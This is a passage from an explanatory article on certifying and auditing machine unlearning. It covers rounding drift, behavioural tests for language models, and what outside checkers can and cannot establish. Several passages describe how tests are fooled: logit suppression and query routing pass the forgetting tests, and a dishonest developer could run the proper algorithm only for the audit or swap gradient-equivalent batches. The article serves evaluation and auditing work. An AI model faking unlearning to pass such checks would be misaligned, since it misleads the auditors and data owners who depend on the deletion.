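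H and B must be computed from the exact retained data, because a server's running totals can drift, and a model that perfectly solves the equation built from those totals can still be wrong. For example, single-precision numbers hold only about seven digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 is stored as 100,000,000. If the record that contributed the 100,000,000 is later deleted, the total becomes 0 instead of 1.

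Zhao and colleagues simulated long series of deletions in single precision and required the distance between each model's weights and the retrained weights to be within 0.1% of the retrained weights' length. Of 9,000 models, 1,703 missed this target. All of these passed a check of the stored equation, but none passed the new check. However, the new check's faster version, which updates its evidence after each deletion, certified only about two thirds of the models that met the target. Rebuilding the evidence for each release raised that share to 99.97%. In double precision, all 9,000 models met the target and both versions certified all of them.

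They also applied the check to four published methods without changing the methods' updates. Two of these, ScaleGUN and CEU, remove data from models trained on graphs, such as networks of papers that cite one another.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Newton-step removal (Guo and colleagues) | In three runs of 232 to 277 deletions, the budget ran out 0, 2 and 4 deletions earlier |
| Newton step followed by noise (Zou and colleagues) | In 100 single-record deletions, the distance from the retrained weights was at most 87% of the proven limit |
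| ScaleGUN | All 15 certificates held and used at most 1.3% of their budget |
| CEU | The median distance from the retrained weights was 8.9%, against a target of 0.1% |

For Newton-step removal, the strict check would trigger retraining slightly earlier. A more direct check of the same weights showed that the original method was already retraining sooner than necessary. The CEU result doesn't refute CEU's certificate, which relies on random noise and doesn't guarantee weights within 0.1% of the retrained ones.

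The number format used for release can rule out a guarantee regardless of the unlearning method. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 uses more of them for range and fewer for precision. Rounding to BF16 changes a weight by up to 0.4%, compared with about 0.05% for FP16 in its normal range. Zhao and colleagues proved that, for one classifier, no BF16 weights could meet the 0.1% target, while FP16 and single precision could. Converting a certified model to another format produces a new model, which needs its own check.

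The largest test used a linear classifier with 3,073 weights on top of a frozen language model with three billion weights. Checking a release took about one second with the faster version and 2.6 seconds with fresh evidence. The faster version needed less computation overall once the developer checked more than about 22 releases per 1,000 deletions. It can't cover a whole network, because its memory use grows with the square of the number of features and it requires retraining to have a unique solution.

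### Tests without a retrained model

Evaluators of entire language models usually have to rely on behavioural tests, often with no retrained model for comparison. In July 2026, Yang and Yeung checked in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* whether such tests would approve a model that had been retrained. Their "certificate" means passing a set of tests and involves no ε or δ.

They taught nine small language models four invented facts to forget and four to retain, with five random seeds each, which gave 45 cases. In each case they also trained a reference model without the facts to be forgotten. They then produced 820 unlearned models with various methods and applied three tests:

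- **Forgetting:** new paraphrases of the forgotten facts must not be significantly easier for the model than invented facts it never saw, after adjusting for how hard the base model finds each one.
- **Retention:** the loss on the retained facts must be at most 0.5 nats. One extra nat of loss means that the model gives the right answer about 2.7 times less probability.
- **Round trip:** after relearning the forgotten facts, the model must behave almost like the original, with a difference of at most 0.5 nats.

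The retrained model passed the forgetting test in 43 of 45 cases, the retention test in 11, the round trip in 7, and all three in only one. Only three of the 820 unlearned models passed all three tests. The original model had been taught the retained facts but still failed the retention test in 41 cases, so the threshold was too strict for even the original training to satisfy.

The forgetting test can also fail for lack of data. With four forgotten facts and four unseen ones, there are only 70 possible rankings, so the probability of any result arising by chance is at least 1 in 70. Correcting for 20 candidate models requires a probability of 1 in 400 or lower, so the test could never reject a model. With 16 unseen facts, there are 4,845 possible rankings, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 models.

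Yang and Yeung then based the thresholds on the retrained model's own results and allowed for the variation between repeated retrainings. The revised test certified 38 models in 15 of the 45 cases and abstained in the other 30. Of these models, 29 belonged to the Qwen family, which had the loosest tolerance because its retraining runs varied most. When the strictest family's tolerance was applied to every model, only four passed. The revised test also doesn't remove the need for retraining, because its thresholds come from the retrained model.

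A model can pass tests based on its answers without having unlearned anything. Yang and Yeung took the original model and subtracted 10 from the score of every word piece in the answers it was supposed to forget, leaving what it had learned unchanged. The result passed the forgetting test in 28 of 45 cases and passed every test based only on the model's answers in 12. They also faked unlearning by sending questions about the supposedly forgotten subjects to the base model and all other questions to the original. This passed the forgetting test in 10 cases.

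The comparison with unseen facts also fails when a model can infer forgotten facts from what it retains. On TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, even the retrained model had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten answers, compared with about 8 on unrelated new ones. The forgetting test rejected every unlearned model.

### What an outside checker can establish

Someone who can only query a model can show that unlearning failed, for instance by getting the model to repeat a deleted secret that appears nowhere else, but can't show that it succeeded. A model could answer any finite list of questions as a retrained model would and still reveal the deleted knowledge in response to others.

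Membership inference through queries also needs a fair comparison. Tu and colleagues run the process twice, swapping the forget set and the unused test set the second time, instead of averaging over all ways of splitting the data. Every attack still scores zero against a retrained model. If the two runs use random splits that overlap, some attack can achieve the highest possible score even against a retrained model.

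Estimating ε requires more cooperation from the developer, who has to repeat training and unlearning on data the checker chooses. The six-batch audit needed about 1,100 such runs for each setting. Such an audit tests the algorithm, so a dishonest developer could run the algorithm properly for the audit and release a different model.

A checker who has the weights can run recovery attacks, which expose suppression that queries miss. If the model is convex and the checker also has the retained data, the checker can use the calculations in executable certificates to bound the distance between the model's weights and the retrained weights. But the checker can't prove from the weights alone that a record was removed. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets with no example in common can produce the same weights, because different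 batches can have almost the same average gradient. The checker also can't determine ε from one set of weights, because ε describes how the weights vary over many runs.

A training record lets a checker examine the process itself. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, describes three approaches. The checker can replay recorded steps and accept them if the results differ from the recorded ones by less than a threshold. Trusted hardware, such as Intel's SGX, can protect the computation from tampering. Cryptographic proofs can show that the computation followed the rules without the checker repeating it. Replay is the weakest against a dishonest developer, who could replace the batches that contained a deleted record with others with nearly the same gradients.

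The checker also has to know that the developer used the right data for unlearning. *zkUnlearner* (2025) aims to prove that the new dataset is the old one minus exactly the requested records, without revealing the data. Without such a proof, a developer could secretly add records or remove extra ones. *ZK-APEX* (2025) notes that earlier cryptographic proofs are impractical to generate because they cover full retraining, so it develops proofs for approximate unlearning instead.

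A valid proof that the prescribed program ran doesn't show that the theorem behind the program is correct or that the developer deleted every copy of the original model. Zhao and colleagues point out that it also doesn't show how much rounding error the program accumulated.
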